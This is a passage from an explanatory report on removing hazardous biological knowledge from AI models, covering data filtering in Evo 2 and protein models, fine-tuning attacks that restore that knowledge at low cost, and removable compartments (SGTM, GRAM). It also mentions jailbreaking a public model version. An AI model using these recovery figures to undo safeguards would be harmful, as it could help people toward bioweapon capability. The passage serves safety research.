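Restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and suppression caused almost no loss on general text. The ratio was three in the smallest model and grew with model size. The advantage looks smaller on medical questions, where the suppressed model was no more resistant than the token-filtered one by the end of a longer attack. For scale, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training tokens.

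### Filtered viruses in biological models

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests built to measure how well this exclusion worked.

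They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on several related virus species and tested it on one they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip, it predicted that species about as well as the harmless DNA it had originally trained on. Results were much weaker when they held back a whole genus, the next larger group. In one virus family, 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

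In the second test, the researchers had Evo 2 rank mutations by their effect on viral proteins and compared the ranking with laboratory results. They used a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2 scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip. The second score was similar to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

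Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result, 0.159, without changing the model, by training a probe on its activations using 5,600 laboratory measurements. Another probe predicted how dangerous different influenza strains are to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. They conclude that the model had picked up hazardous knowledge despite the filter.

Part of that success came from the probes' own training examples. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to a Llama language model that had never trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better than Llama on mutations and 77% better on influenza, so Llama must have reached correlations of about 0.10 and 0.26. Evo 2's activations clearly contained useful information, but it may have been general knowledge of genomes that the probe could apply to viruses. Filtering the training data can't remove that knowledge without removing most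 of biology.

Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM 2 is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, so the comparison with it also sets a low standard. Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarize the work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* and say that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

Nobody had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with, so Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models, with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and barely affected results on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins cost between $47 and $79 and restored the model's ability to predict viral sequences.

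They also found that models mostly needed data from a virus family to do well on that family, which is encouraging for efforts to restrict particular data. But fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, restored part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. They trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

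### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the studies seem to contradict each other.

| Study | Model | Filtered material | Retraining and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B language model | Text related to WMDP biology | Still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1B language model | Medical documents | Recovered after 0.1 million tokens |
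| Wei and colleagues | 7B DNA model | Viruses of eukaryotes | Recovered in 50 steps for a species with close relatives in the data |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3B protein model | Viral proteins | Recovered for up to $79 |

Some of the disagreement is about how much compute an attack must need before a model counts as resistant. Maiwald and colleagues' attack needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models took about 13, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Although the attacks were of similar size, Deep Ignorance reported state-of-the-art resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues described their result as not durable.

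The studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, which a model has to learn more or less one at a time. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles. Their unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, whereas the attacker's retraining used the same kind of research article that appeared in the test. A little training on the vocabulary and style of these articles may have been enough to match the unfiltered model, without teaching much medicine. This probably explains most of the gap between 0.1 million and 305 million tokens, though the models also differed in size and training.

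The effect of filtering also depends on how closely the removed material resembles what remains. Virus species in the same genus have similar genomes, so a model trained on several can predict another. Models' failure to generalise across genera supports this explanation. A specific fact about a laboratory technique is harder to guess from related facts.

Viral sequences are also easier to get than text that explains how to use a virus as a weapon. Most sequences are in public databases, already sorted by species, and an attacker can download them, whereas finding the text takes knowledge of the subject. Filtering therefore gives the most protection when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

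### Removable compartments

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data produces a model that lacks it for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants to give those researchers a version with the knowledge has to pay for another training run. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to collect hazardous knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer can later delete.

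To do this, it blocks some of the changes that each training example would make to the weights. If the text is about virology, only the changes to the virology compartment go through, so the knowledge accumulates there.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which reserves a small share of the existing weights in every layer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed another called GRAM, which adds new modules to every layer, one for each hazardous subject. The two methods use and update weights as follows:

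| Method and training text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, labelled hazardous | All | Compartment only |
| SGTM, labelled harmless | All except the compartment | All except the compartment |
| SGTM, unlabelled | All | All |
| GRAM, hazardous | General weights and the matching module | The module always, the general weights some of the time |
| GRAM, harmless | General weights, sometimes with one random module | All weights in use |

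Switching off the compartment while the model reads harmless text teaches the rest of the model to work without it. In GRAM, a layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = general part + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting m to 0 or deleting the module removes that module's contribution.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a part of the model that they could delete. After the deletion, the model was worse at biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology-related fine-tuning, the same as with the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after unlearning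 with RMU. The main drawback was that the model learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

Compartments have their clearest advantage when some hazardous text is mislabelled or unlabelled. This happens often, since Shilov and colleagues report that fewer than half of the documents flagged by the Deep Ignorance filter were hazardous, and a filter that flagged fewer documents would miss more hazardous ones. They tested the problem by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

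This seems to happen because new text mostly changes the weights already used to predict similar text. Once the compartment contains some Spanish, the model uses it to predict Spanish, so more Spanish text mostly changes the compartment's weights. Measurements of the gradients supported this.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post on the original method, relies heavily on this advantage. One reader replied that leading companies care most about performance, where filtering does better, and that there was stronger evidence that filtering resists retraining. The later SGTM results partly address the second objection, but only for a very small model.

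### Sixteen versions from one training run

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. A developer who filtered the training data instead would have to train 16 separate models to get the same range of versions.

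The researchers compared five of these versions with five separately filtered models. GRAM matched the filtered models on both retained and removed knowledge, and took a fifth as much training. All four modules also worked well together, although the model had never trained with more than one switched on. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through.

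Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the research, says that training freezes the general weights when the model reads hazardous text. In the 800-million-parameter test, training froze them on only about half of the hazardous batches. The researchers let the general weights learn from the rest because some shared learning makes the modules more capable, but this also lets some hazardous knowledge into the part of the model that everyone receives.

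GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method it was compared with. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also didn't test the effect of training the model to behave as an assistant, which could blur the separation between modules.

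For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing, so people who download the model couldn't switch them back on. A company that hosts its model could keep them for vetted customers. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differed in their modules as well as their classifiers, someone who jailbroke the public version would still be using a model with the hazardous modules off. The company would still have to protect the complete model from theft.

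Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. Researchers have tested it only on models with up to 5 billion parameters, and measured only how well those models predict text. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science for any method to separate the two.

### What developers say about released models

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do some basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. When EleutherAI announced Deep Ignorance in 2025, it noted that some developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight model GPT-OSS, had reported safety filtering, but none had described their methods, how much data they removed, or how filtering affected their models' abilities.

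*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the Beam language model removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data, and that they plan to add detection for individual harms in future training. A developer that says it filtered its data for safety may therefore not have removed information about weapons.

Anthropic has published more research on filtering than most companies, but it doesn't say in its account of its 2025 experiment or its summary of GRAM whether it trained the Claude models it sells on data filtered for weapons information. The company judges the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 capable of meaningful help with some weapons, despite any filtering it may have done.
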